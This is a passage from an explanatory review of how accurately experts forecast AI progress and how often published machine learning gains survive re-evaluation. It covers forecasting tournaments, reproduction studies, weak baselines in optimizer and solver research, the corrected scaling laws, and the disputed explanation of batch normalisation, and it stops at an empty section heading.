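The same advances in language models drove all four outcomes, so the four questions are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Assuming the domain experts' probabilities were right, the chance of all four outcomes occurring would be about 0.2 per cent if they were independent, but 8.6 per cent if the other three always occurred whenever the least likely one did.

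Across the tournament's 38 resolved questions, taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual. Disagreement between forecasters was therefore a large source of error. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a later survey series, similarly attributes roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between them. The tournament's medians still did no better than extending past trends.

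Feedback seems to help some forecasters more than others. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises an experiment by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. At first, both experts and superforecasters predicted scores that were far too low. By the second year, machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters still underestimated progress.

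More recently, experts have erred in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who made forecasts for the end of 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less.

| Quantity | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
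| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. It was about half the true figure for revenue and three times the true figure for public concern. The forecasters came mainly through an AI newsletter and social media, and half of them expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. A group with more typical views might have forecast too low more often.

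The direction of the error depends partly on who makes the forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it slightly.

The same people can err in both directions. The scenario *AI 2027* described very rapid AI progress from 2025 onwards. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace they had predicted, and in July they raised the figure to about 75 per cent. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) were surprised in the other direction, because estimates from METR implied that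 AI was already speeding up AI development by as much as it does five months later in the scenario.

Expert panels were still underestimating some measures of AI progress in 2026. Between 20 April and 11 May, the panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) predicted how long a software task AI could complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs for the task. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. By 8 May, before the survey closed, a new model had reached 3.1 hours.

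### Why accurate forecasters can look too cautious

A forecaster can seem to underestimate large changes without having any bias. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five AI models to predict how much each of 269 changes to a machine learning program would alter its score. For each model, they fitted a straight line to the predictions as a function of the actual changes. Every line had a slope below one. For an actual improvement of two units, the best model predicted about 1.2 on average. They concluded that all five models systematically underestimate the size of changes.

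That conclusion doesn't follow from the slopes. Suppose a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, so that whenever it predicts a change p, the actual change y averages p. The covariance of p and y then equals the variance of p, and the slope of the fitted line is

Cov(p, y)/Var(y) = Var(p)/Var(y) = R²,

where R² is the squared correlation between predictions and outcomes. Unless the forecaster is perfect, R² is below one, and so is the slope. Extreme results usually owe something to luck, and a sensible forecast doesn't anticipate luck.

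To test whether predictions are too small, one has to reverse the regression and fit actual changes as a function of predicted ones. The new slope is R² divided by the first slope, and a value above one would mean that the predictions were too small.

| Model | R² | Slope of predictions on outcomes | Slope of outcomes on predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
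| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

All five values in the last column are below one, so the models' predictions were too extreme. When Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement one unit larger, the actual improvement was only about 0.8 units larger.

The same problem can affect the record of human forecasts. Anyone who selects the benchmarks on which AI improved most will find forecasts that were too low, even if experts were right on average. The 2022 tournament avoided some of this by fixing its questions in advance. But its Olympiad question asked for the year of the first gold medal, so an early win could count against the forecasters, while a late one would have left the question unresolved. The comparison of human and AI ideas is less prone to this problem because Si and colleagues grouped the ideas by source rather than by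 how well they worked.

Good researchers don't need accurate predictions if they can run experiments and respond to the results. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had AI models and 24 human experts design experiments for eight machine learning problems, while a fixed AI agent wrote the code. The best expert attempt needed 2.3 times as much computing as Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (interval 1.15 to 4.37). In a separate test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 of these experiments. The best model closed only about half of the gap between the error from repeating the previous score and the lowest achievable error. Jaffe and Sherburn measured the size of these errors but not their direction, and did not ask the human experts for predictions.

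The experts were better than the models at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical training runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Measuring the variation between runs protects against mistaking a lucky run for a better method, and a prediction made in nine minutes cannot provide that protection.

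### One kind of optimism or several

Experts' errors lean in different directions on different topics, so a single tendency to expect good news doesn't explain them. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters who underestimated AI overestimated green technology. Their median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Domain experts were further off, at 0.60 million. Reviewers in the study by Si and colleagues overrated the effectiveness of AI-generated ideas by almost two points but were right on average about human ones.

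Experts' overly optimistic predictions mostly concern a particular idea or tool, while their overly pessimistic ones concern the progress of AI as a whole. Experts can make both errors because a field advances through its most successful attempts. Suppose a hundred teams each try an idea that has a 5 per cent chance of producing a breakthrough, and experts believe the chance is 15 per cent. The chance of at least one breakthrough is over 99 per cent either way, so overrating each idea hardly changes what experts should expect of the field. They could still expect too little of it if they underestimate how many teams are trying or how quickly successful methods spread.

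The evidence that experts err in a consistent direction is strongest for the AI ideas, where the bias appeared across many separate projects. It is weaker for AI tools, because the 2025 trial measured one effect in one setting. It is also weaker for benchmark progress, because the underestimates of the early 2020s largely reflect one surge. Wen and colleagues found shared errors in choosing between methods but did not establish a general direction.

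Marking down every favorable prediction to correct for optimism would therefore have improved the ratings of AI ideas and the forecasts for the developer trial, but made most of the 2022 forecasts of AI progress worse. The studies' results may also differ because different people made the predictions. No study had the same machine learning experts predict both the success of individual ideas and the progress of the field.

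## Reproductions and re-evaluations: which way published results miss

Published papers contain far more claims to check than forecasting studies do. When reviewers accept a paper that reports a three-point gain over its baseline, readers usually assume another team could find roughly the same gain. If the errors in accepted claims were only random, re-evaluations under equal conditions would raise reported gains about as often as they lowered them. In practice, re-evaluations mostly lower the gains, often by more than half.

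Reproductions are a weaker test. If baseline B was barely tuned in the original paper, a perfect reproduction will produce the same low score for B and the same high score for method A, and the gain will seem real even if A is no better than B.

The machine learning researcher Edward Raff tried to reimplement 255 papers without their authors' code and succeeded with 162, or 64 per cent, according to *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026). He avoided the code partly because it may contain bugs that improve the results, as he explains in *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* (The Gradient). But a failure could mean that the paper overstated its result, that it left out a necessary detail or that Raff made a mistake, so we can't infer from the 64 per cent which way published results miss.

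Other early studies did find that published results tended to overstate progress. In 2019, Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues examined 18 neural-network methods for recommending items such as films. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and simple older methods often beat six of those seven. A year later, Kevin Musgrave and colleagues re-evaluated metric learning, which trains a model to place similar images close together. Papers had claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods, but under equal conditions the improvement was marginal at best.

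Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan studied data leakage, in which information about the test data reaches a model during training. Leakage usually raises a model's score, because the model has in effect been trained on some of the answers. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reports that Kapoor and Narayanan gathered evidence of such problems in 294 articles from 17 fields. Many of these articles applied machine learning to other sciences, so their reviewers may not have been expert judges of machine learning.

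### How honest comparisons become too favorable

Suppose a team invents method A and spends months tuning its hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training, but copies the settings for baseline B from an earlier paper. If careful tuning adds three points to either method's score, A will lead by about three points even if the two methods are equally good.

The team may also try several variants of A and report the best. Suppose ten variants are equally good, and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of σ. The errors average zero, but the team reports the score with the largest error, which averages 1.54σ. With two variants, the reported score would be 0.56σ too high on average, and with a hundred, 2.51σ. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Unlike the advantage from unequal tuning, it disappears when somebody runs the winning variant again.

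*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested a small language model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition. The model averaged 28.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs that differed only in random seed. A team that reported the best of ten such runs would overstate the model's score by 7.4 points on average.

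Trying many variants is still worthwhile if some really are better. If the true differences between ten variants have the same standard deviation, σ, as the random errors, the highest scorer will on average look 2.18σ better than the mean variant, and half of that lead will be real.

A larger test reduces the part of a measured gain that comes from luck. *TAME* (2026) describes experiments with a system that repeatedly edits a prompt and keeps any edit that scores higher on a validation set, the questions used to choose between versions. With ten questions per category, the final gain measured on the validation set was 0.05 to 0.07 higher than the true gain, which was about 0.4. With 40 questions per category, the difference fell to about 0.01, which chance alone could explain.

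Publication adds another selection effect. Suppose many teams each test an idea that makes no difference, and publish only if the measured gain is above zero. The published gains will average 0.80σ, even though each paper honestly reports the only experiment its team ran.

*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews research on a technique that creates artificial examples of a rare class to help train classifiers. Of the 69 studies that proposed a method, 68 reported their own as the best overall. The remaining study was also the only one that had registered its protocol in advance. Whenever a later study included a method that an earlier study had ranked best, it ranked that method below its own. Newer methods may be better, but when almost every study ranks its own method first, that ranking is very weak evidence about which method to use.

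### Weak baselines in one field

McGreivy and Hakim counted these problems in research that uses machine learning to solve partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as pressure and velocity vary in space and time. Standard solvers approximate the solution numerically, often on a grid. A coarser grid makes a solver faster but less accurate, so comparing a fast, rough machine learning solver with a slow, precise standard one is weak evidence of which is more efficient.

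McGreivy and Hakim count a comparison as fair if the two solvers have equal accuracy or equal running time, and if the standard solver is an efficient one for that equation. They searched for every article up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed or use of computation with a standard solver's. Of the 82 articles, 76 claimed that machine learning outperformed the standard solver. Sixty of those 76 (79 per cent) failed at least one condition, 14 met both, and two were uncertain. The fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains.

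They also repeated the main comparison from ten articles using stronger baselines. The standard solver did better in seven, and the advantage of machine learning shrank in the other three. The table lists five of the ten comparisons.

| Equation | Reported speed of the machine learning solver | Speed against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional fluid flow | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
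| Two-dimensional fluid flow, another article | 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| One-dimensional advection | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| One-dimensional Burgers' equation | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Two-dimensional Poisson equation | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

The ten reruns can't show which direction errors tend to go, because replacing a baseline with a stronger one can only make the new method look worse. The count of 60 in 76 is better evidence, since it covers every relevant article that McGreivy and Hakim could find. The count still depends on their judgment, although they gave articles the benefit of the doubt when unsure. They also looked only for comparisons that handicapped the standard solver, so the count leaves out errors in the other direction. Some researchers may have tuned their machine learning solver badly, for example, though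 they had good reason to tune it well.

To measure selective reporting, McGreivy and Hakim took a random sample of 60 articles about physics-informed neural networks, which researchers know are slower than standard solvers on these problems. Only 12 per cent mentioned relative efficiency anywhere, and only 8 per cent did so in the abstract. Of the 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard solver, 80 per cent put the claim in the abstract. Researchers who expect to lose a comparison seem to leave it out, which makes the literature too favorable even where each published comparison is fair.

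### Reasoning models and optimizers

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by rewarding good answers. In early 2025, many teams used it to improve small models' mathematical reasoning, and Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the resulting models. They ran every model with the same evaluation software on the same type of hardware, chose the best sampling settings for each, and averaged ten runs on the smallest tests. The table shows each model's gain over the one its developers started from.

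| Model | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 | Gain on AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | +0.2 | −1.0 | +3.5 |
| Open-RS2 | +2.6 | +0.4 | +1.5 |
| Open-RS3 | +1.0 | +2.4 | −2.3 |
| LIMR | +10.0 | −0.9 | +6.0 |
| DeepScaleR | +8.3 | +8.0 | +4.7 |
| OpenThinker (7 billion parameters) | +18.2 | +18.7 | +18.6 |

The reported gains for the three Open-RS models were 10 to 15 per cent. In the new tests, the gains average about one point, and none is statistically significant. Small real gains remain possible, because even with ten runs per model, the differences on AIME 2024 have standard errors of two to three points.

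LIMR gained ten points on the 2024 competition but nothing on the 2025 one, so its developers may have tuned it, perhaps unintentionally, to the older problems. If so, rerunning it on the 2024 problems would keep confirming a gain that doesn't extend to newer problems.

DeepScaleR's and OpenThinker's gains held up on both competitions. OpenThinker's developers had trained it to imitate a stronger model's written solutions instead of using reinforcement learning. The re-evaluation showed that only some of the methods worked, although the published numbers had made them all look successful. These results are for small models from early 2025 and do not show how well reinforcement learning works on larger ones.

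Unequal tuning is easiest to see in research on optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. For years, AdamW was the standard optimizer for language models, and many papers claimed that a new optimizer could train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. For each optimizer, they changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept any value that clearly improved the result, and repeated this until no change helped. They ran this full search on smaller models, then used the results to choose settings for the largest.

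They measured speed by how much training data AdamW would need to match a rival. For each model size, they fitted AdamW's loss, a measure of its prediction error, as

L(D) = αD^(−B) + β,

where D is the amount of training data and α, B and β are constants. If a new optimizer reaches some loss after D₁ words of text, and the curve shows that AdamW would need D₂ words to reach it, the speedup is D₂/D₁.

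No alternative achieved a speedup above 1.4, and the best speedup fell to about 1.1 on models with 1.2 billion parameters. A speedup of 2 would halve the data needed, while 1.4 saves 29 per cent and 1.1 only 9 per cent.

The main reason was that several papers used the same weak baseline, AdamW with settings copied from the published recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 language model. Wen, Hall and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. That matches the whole gain claimed for many new optimizers. Because the papers shared this baseline, their errors were correlated.

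Besides tuning, researchers can forget to equalise how often models predict an event. *A Free Knob* (2026) re-evaluates six versions of storm forecasting models after adjusting each model's outputs so that it predicts intense storms about as often as they occur. In one comparison from the literature, this reduced the new model's gain from 47.4 to 18.9 per cent. The adjustment changed the winner in 51 of 450 comparisons between the six.

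### The large reproductions of 2026

Recent results mostly seem to reproduce. In *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled ICML 2026 spotlight papers that had released code. They dropped papers with missing files, very high computing requirements or closed models, which left 36. Five people, who could use coding agents, then tried to repeat 1,463 measurements of the papers' own methods. The new results were compatible with the published ones for 70.3 per cent of the measurements and incompatible for 12.5 per cent. They could not run the rest because of missing files, faulty code or a lack of computing power. Of the measurements they could run, 85 per cent matched.

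The test was a lenient one. A published score usually counted as compatible if it lay within

2.776 × √(1 + 1/5) × s = 3.04s

of the average of the five new results, where s is their standard deviation. A team that had published the best of ten equally good runs would overstate its score by only 1.54 standard deviations on average, so it would usually pass. Wang and colleagues also left out baselines, and their rule counted a score that was too high as a mismatch just like one that was too low. The 85 per cent therefore shows that authors mostly report numbers that their code can produce, but most of the claimed gains could still be too large.

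Reproductions by AI agents have lower success rates, partly because the agents make mistakes. Wang and colleagues gave four models the original code for the 1,029 measurements that people had already reproduced. The weakest model reproduced 67.6 per cent of them and the strongest 89.2 per cent.

Salunkhe and colleagues had four agents try to reproduce the central result of each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. The best agent succeeded on 41 per cent of the papers that had released code, data and a trained model, and on 27 per cent of those without a trained model. A different agent did best on papers without code, reproducing 15 per cent. The agents did not use the strongest models of 2026, and their failed attempts used on average only 29 per cent of the computing budget, so the rates reflect the agents' abilities more than the papers' reproducibility.

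A bug in released code can also make a sound paper look wrong. One paper in Wang and colleagues' sample reported a loss of 2.303 on a set of images. An agent running the released code got 8.898, because the code gave all 10,000 test images the same label. With the bug fixed, the loss was 2.288, close to the reported value.

The largest effort was the ICML 2026 Open Reproductions, a 19-day event in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to check accepted papers. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that an automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51 per cent of 2,226 papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23 per cent. Separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 of the papers.

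The 23 per cent counts every paper with at least one doubtful claim, out of about 16 claims per paper on average, so it is not a rate of false papers. Some tests were also very small. In *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, JIghomena tried ten mathematics problems in place of a paper's actual experiments. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) reports that the organisers withdrew one finding that a paper was wrong after noticing that the reproduction had compared running times in different units. The figure also can't show whether papers more often overstate or understate their results, because participants had little reason to call a claim false if a method did better than reported.

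Dong and colleagues asked authors to explain in advance what their code could reproduce, and then had an agent check 133 tables and figures from 36 papers accepted at another conference. The agent could not reproduce 85 of them, but for 68 of those it found no reason to ask the authors for a correction or explanation. The data might be private, for example, or the full experiment might take too long to run.

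### Are the re-evaluators biased too?

Researchers who rerun published work also choose what to report, and a surprising failure is easier to publish than a confirmation. The ICML event offered a prize for the best falsification or negative result, according to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026). This selection produces the winner's curse in reverse. Someone who reruns ten equally sound results once each and writes about only the worst will, on average, make it look 1.54 standard deviations worse than it is.

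Re-evaluators may also choose work they already suspect. This could explain much of the result of a ten-paper study, but it explains less when a review covers a whole literature, as the reviews of equation solvers and SMOTE tried to do. The study by Hochlehnert and colleagues falls in between, since it tested many well-known models but not a random sample.

Re-evaluators may tune old methods better than new ones, which is harder to rule out. An expert on standard solvers may get better results from them than from a neural network that somebody else designed. Shepperd and colleagues cite an analysis of software defect prediction in which the research group that did the work affected the results more than the choice of algorithm did. That could apply to re-evaluators as much as to the people who invent methods.

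Such choices can lead even careful re-evaluators to disagree about which new optimizer is best. Semenov and colleagues found that AdEMAMix and Mars outperformed Muon. At about the same time, Wen, Hall and colleagues found that Muon did better than Mars. They attribute most of the difference to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update, which was much smaller in the most thoroughly tuned experiments by Semenov and colleagues. The two teams also chose different learning rates for larger models.

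Wen, Hall and colleagues are less likely to be wrong that the claimed gains over AdamW were too large. The paper introducing the optimizer Soap tuned AdamW separately and claimed a speedup of only 1.4 times. Of the claims Wen, Hall and colleagues tested, this one came closest to what they measured. If their tests had favored AdamW, Soap's advantage should have shrunk as much as the others did. The claims that shrank most came from papers with weaker baselines, as expected if unequal tuning was the cause.

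Many of the new methods are still improvements, and the re-evaluations show that authors exaggerate a field's progress more often than they invent it. Three of the ten machine learning solvers still beat the baseline after McGreivy and Hakim strengthened it, and several optimizers remained faster than a well-tuned AdamW.

### Authors' errors and reviewers' errors

Judges can be unbiased even when the literature is biased. Suppose papers in some field overstate their gains by one point on average. A reviewer who reads a claim of three points and expects a true gain of two will be too high on some papers and too low on others, but will have no systematic error. If she believes all three points, her estimates will be one point too high on average, just as the papers' claims are.

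She can work out part of the discount without suspecting anyone of bad practice. Suppose true gains in a field average μ with a standard deviation of τ, and measuring a gain adds a random error with a standard deviation of σ. If both follow a normal distribution, the best estimate after seeing a reported gain g is

μ + (g − μ) × τ²/(τ² + σ²).

If μ, τ and σ all equal one point, she should expect a gain of three points when a paper reports five, but she needs no discount when it reports one. Above that point, the discount grows with the reported gain, which fits McGreivy and Hakim's finding that the articles with weak baselines reported the largest gains. The formula accounts for ordinary luck and the publication of lucky results. Weak baselines and choosing among many runs call for a further discount, which depends on how the experiments were done.

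*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* scores each study on seven points of good experimental practice that take little effort to follow and that a reviewer can check from the paper. The median study met three of them, and the median rose only from three before 2010 to four since 2021. If reviewers had insisted on these points, studies would presumably have met more of them. But a reviewer may accept a paper while doubting the size of its gain, so weak enforcement doesn't prove that reviewers believed the reported gains.

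In McGreivy and Hakim's review, 29 of the 38 most cited articles that claimed a win for machine learning used a weak baseline, compared with 31 of the 38 least cited. Researchers apparently did little to favor fair comparisons when they chose what to cite, although people cite papers for many reasons besides believing their headline numbers.

Some flaws are too well hidden for reviewers to allow for. The inventors of the optimizer Sophia tuned AdamW's learning rate, as a careful reviewer would ask. But their code did not fully shuffle the training data, which made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower than usual. With properly shuffled data, Wen, Hall and colleagues found no significant speedup from Sophia for models under half a billion parameters. McGreivy and Hakim write that even researchers who have designed solvers for years can find it hard to predict which one will be fastest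 on a given equation. Many reviewers of machine learning papers have no such experience, so they may all miss the same weak baseline.

The best evidence that experts do discount published gains is their choice of optimizer. Wen, Hall and colleagues note that most companies training large models had kept using AdamW despite many claims of large speedups from other optimizers, though the Chinese model Kimi K2 was a notable exception. If the companies' engineers had believed that a new optimizer would halve the cost of training, they would have had a strong reason to switch. But companies can test an optimizer on small models before an expensive training run, while reviewers usually have to judge the gain from the paper alone. The companies' caution may therefore come from their own experiments rather than from reading papers sceptically.

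## Mistakes that whole fields shared

From 2020 to 2022, several developers of large language models built their largest models using a published rule about model size that turned out to be wrong. Developers were much less wary of this rule than of new optimizers, although they had strong reasons to get model size right. Training such a model was so expensive that a developer could usually do it only once.

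### Model size or data?

Training a language model takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is its number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it learns from. The same amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, studied this trade-off using models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of text as C^0.27, so most of any extra compute should go into a larger model.

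Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They estimated the exponent for model size in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, which means that model size and training text should grow about equally as compute increases.

| Increase in compute | Model size, 2020 rule | Text, 2020 rule | Model size, 2022 rule | Text, 2022 rule |
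|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 29 times | 3.5 times | 10 times | 10 times |
| 10,000 times | 832 times | 12 times | 100 times | 100 times |

To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and learned from more than four times as much text. It did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests, including the general-knowledge test MMLU, where it scored more than seven percentage points higher.

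The 2020 rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, according to Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. We can estimate roughly what it cost from the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed for a model's loss,

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other two terms are penalties for having too few parameters and too little text. The last column of the table shows the share of each model's compute that would have been enough to reach the same loss with the best balance of parameters and text. It uses constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which refitted the formula (E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348, β = 0.366).

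| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter | Share of compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 | 60% |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 | 300 | 1.7 | 60% |
| LaMDA | 137 | 168 | 1.2 | 50% |
| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 1.1 | 50% |
| MT-NLG | 530 | 270 | 0.5 | 35% |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 1,400 | 20 | 100% |

These estimates ignore differences in architecture and text, but they suggest that the five older models wasted between 40 and 65 per cent of their compute. The rule may not be the only cause, because developers also copied GPT-3's figure of about 300 billion training tokens. Jack Rae, first author of the Gopher paper, helped correct the mistake.

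### Where the exponent of 0.73 came from

Two teams explained the error in 2024. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of it to Kaplan and colleagues leaving embeddings out of their parameter counts. Embeddings are a table that converts each token into a list of numbers. In the formula that Pearce and Song fitted, a model with n other parameters has about 47,491 × n^(1/3) in its embeddings. That is 83 per cent of the total when n is a million, but under 5 per cent when n is a billion.

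For very small models, the total therefore grows only as the cube root of n. According to the loss formula, the best total size grows as C^(β/(α + β)), which is C^0.5 if α and β are equal. Measuring size by n instead replaces α with α/3, so the exponent becomes β/(α/3 + β), which is 0.75 if α and β are equal.

Pearce and Song simulated training runs from the formula, using the range of model sizes in the 2020 study and leaving embeddings out of the parameter count. They got an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. They also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

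Porian and colleagues reproduced the old result in real training runs, then removed its causes one at a time. These are their exponents on one of two web text collections. The exponents on the other were similar.

| Setup | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 study | 0.84 |
| Also count the computation in the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for smaller models | 0.60 |
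| Also match the learning rate's decay to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, without decay | 0.50 |

The first exponent is above 0.73 because the 2020 study had partly corrected for its choice of batch size. Without that correction, its exponent was 0.88. Kaplan and colleagues used the same long warm-up, an initial period in which the learning rate rises from zero, for every model, so small models needed extra text to get through it. This made the best amount of text for small models look too large, so the study underestimated how much that amount must grow for bigger models.

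The two explanations differ on how much each cause mattered, but all the main causes distorted the results for small models more than for large ones. This tilted the fitted line, and the error grew when people extended the line to much larger models.

The results probably misled the field because they looked so neat. The measurements followed smooth curves over many orders of magnitude, and Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings because this made the trends cleaner. Another of their formulas implied that avoiding overfitting would require text to grow as C^0.54, which is close to the 2022 result but faster than their own rule allowed. They pointed out this contradiction and conjectured that the conflicting trends would meet at about the point where language models reach their maximum performance.

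### Errors in the correction

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the 2020 result partly on its learning rate schedule, which was the same for every length of training and so made short runs look worse than they should have. Porian and colleagues knew of no other published explanation. But when they matched the learning rate decay to the length of each run, the exponent fell only from 0.60 to 0.57. Pearce and Song also found that the schedule mattered little. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, still gives a similar explanation, that the 2020 study extrapolated from the early part of training.

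Besiroglu and colleagues found mistakes in the third 2022 estimate, which was based on the loss formula. They recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in a chart in the 2022 paper and fitted the formula again. The published constants implied that a model on Chinchilla's scale should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods gave about 20, the ratio that Chinchilla used.

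The published interval for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was also far too narrow. Such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs, but the team had probably made fewer than 500. One of the paper's lead authors later confirmed that the fitting program had averaged the errors instead of adding them, which made the result so small that the program stopped too early. The team had repeated the fit on resampled data to measure the uncertainty, but the program barely moved from its starting point each time, so the repeated fits agreed closely.

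The figures had been in print for two years, and other researchers had used the constants in theories of scaling and in calculations of how to allocate compute. Anyone who compared the interval with the number of training runs could have seen that something was wrong.

The 2022 paper's main result, about 20 tokens per parameter, has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that all 50 parameter counts in the 2022 paper differ from those given by a standard formula, by 7.4 per cent on average, but that the recalculated counts still give about the same ratio.

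*Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more serious problem with the 2022 formula. The formula adds the penalties for few parameters and little text as if they were independent, which causes systematic errors when a model has far too little text for its parameters, or the reverse. The paper's replacement restores an interaction that the 2020 formula had included. At the largest budgets, the ratio of text to parameters it recommends differs from the 2022 formula's by a factor of a hundred, so the field may have to correct its rule again. Such rules are also hard to check, because many papers leave out details needed for replication, as *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) found in a survey of more than 50.

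### Why batch normalisation works

Researchers can also share a mistaken explanation of a method that works. In 2015, Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs to a network's layers to have a mean of zero and a variance of one across each batch of training examples. It makes training faster and more reliable. Ioffe and Szegedy argued that it does this by reducing "internal covariate shift", the change in the later layers' inputs as the earlier layers learn. They thought that keeping those inputs stable helps because the later layers otherwise have to keep adapting.

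Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues wrote in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) that most deep learning models used batch normalisation, and that the most widely accepted explanation for its success was that it kept the inputs to each layer more stable during training. They tested this explanation by training three versions of an image classifier: one without batch normalisation, one with it, and one with random noise added after each normalisation layer. The noise changed at every step, so the inputs to the layers were less stable than in the network without normalisation. If stability were the reason batch normalisation worked, the noisy network should have trained badly. Instead, it trained almost as well as the normalised network and much better than the one without normalisation.

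Santurkar and colleagues also measured the shift by how much a layer's gradient changes when the layers before it are updated, and found that batch normalisation often increased this change. They proposed that the method works because it makes the loss vary more smoothly as the parameters change, which allows larger training steps. They supported this with measurements and with theorems that hold under certain conditions, but this evidence is less direct than the noise experiment.

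Some experts had already doubted the original explanation. In 2017, Ali Rahimi used it as a central example in a NeurIPS speech that compared deep learning to alchemy. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) calls it the most widespread idea, but cites a warning by Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt that nobody had rigorously shown it to be true.

The method's success probably made the explanation look more credible than it was. Many people could use the method without caring why it worked, so its popularity doesn't tell us how many believed the explanation. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) agrees that the explanation seems invalid, but says it deserves no more criticism than thousands of similarly vague claims made every year. If such claims are that common, this one may be unusual mainly because somebody tested it.

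### The proof that Adam converges

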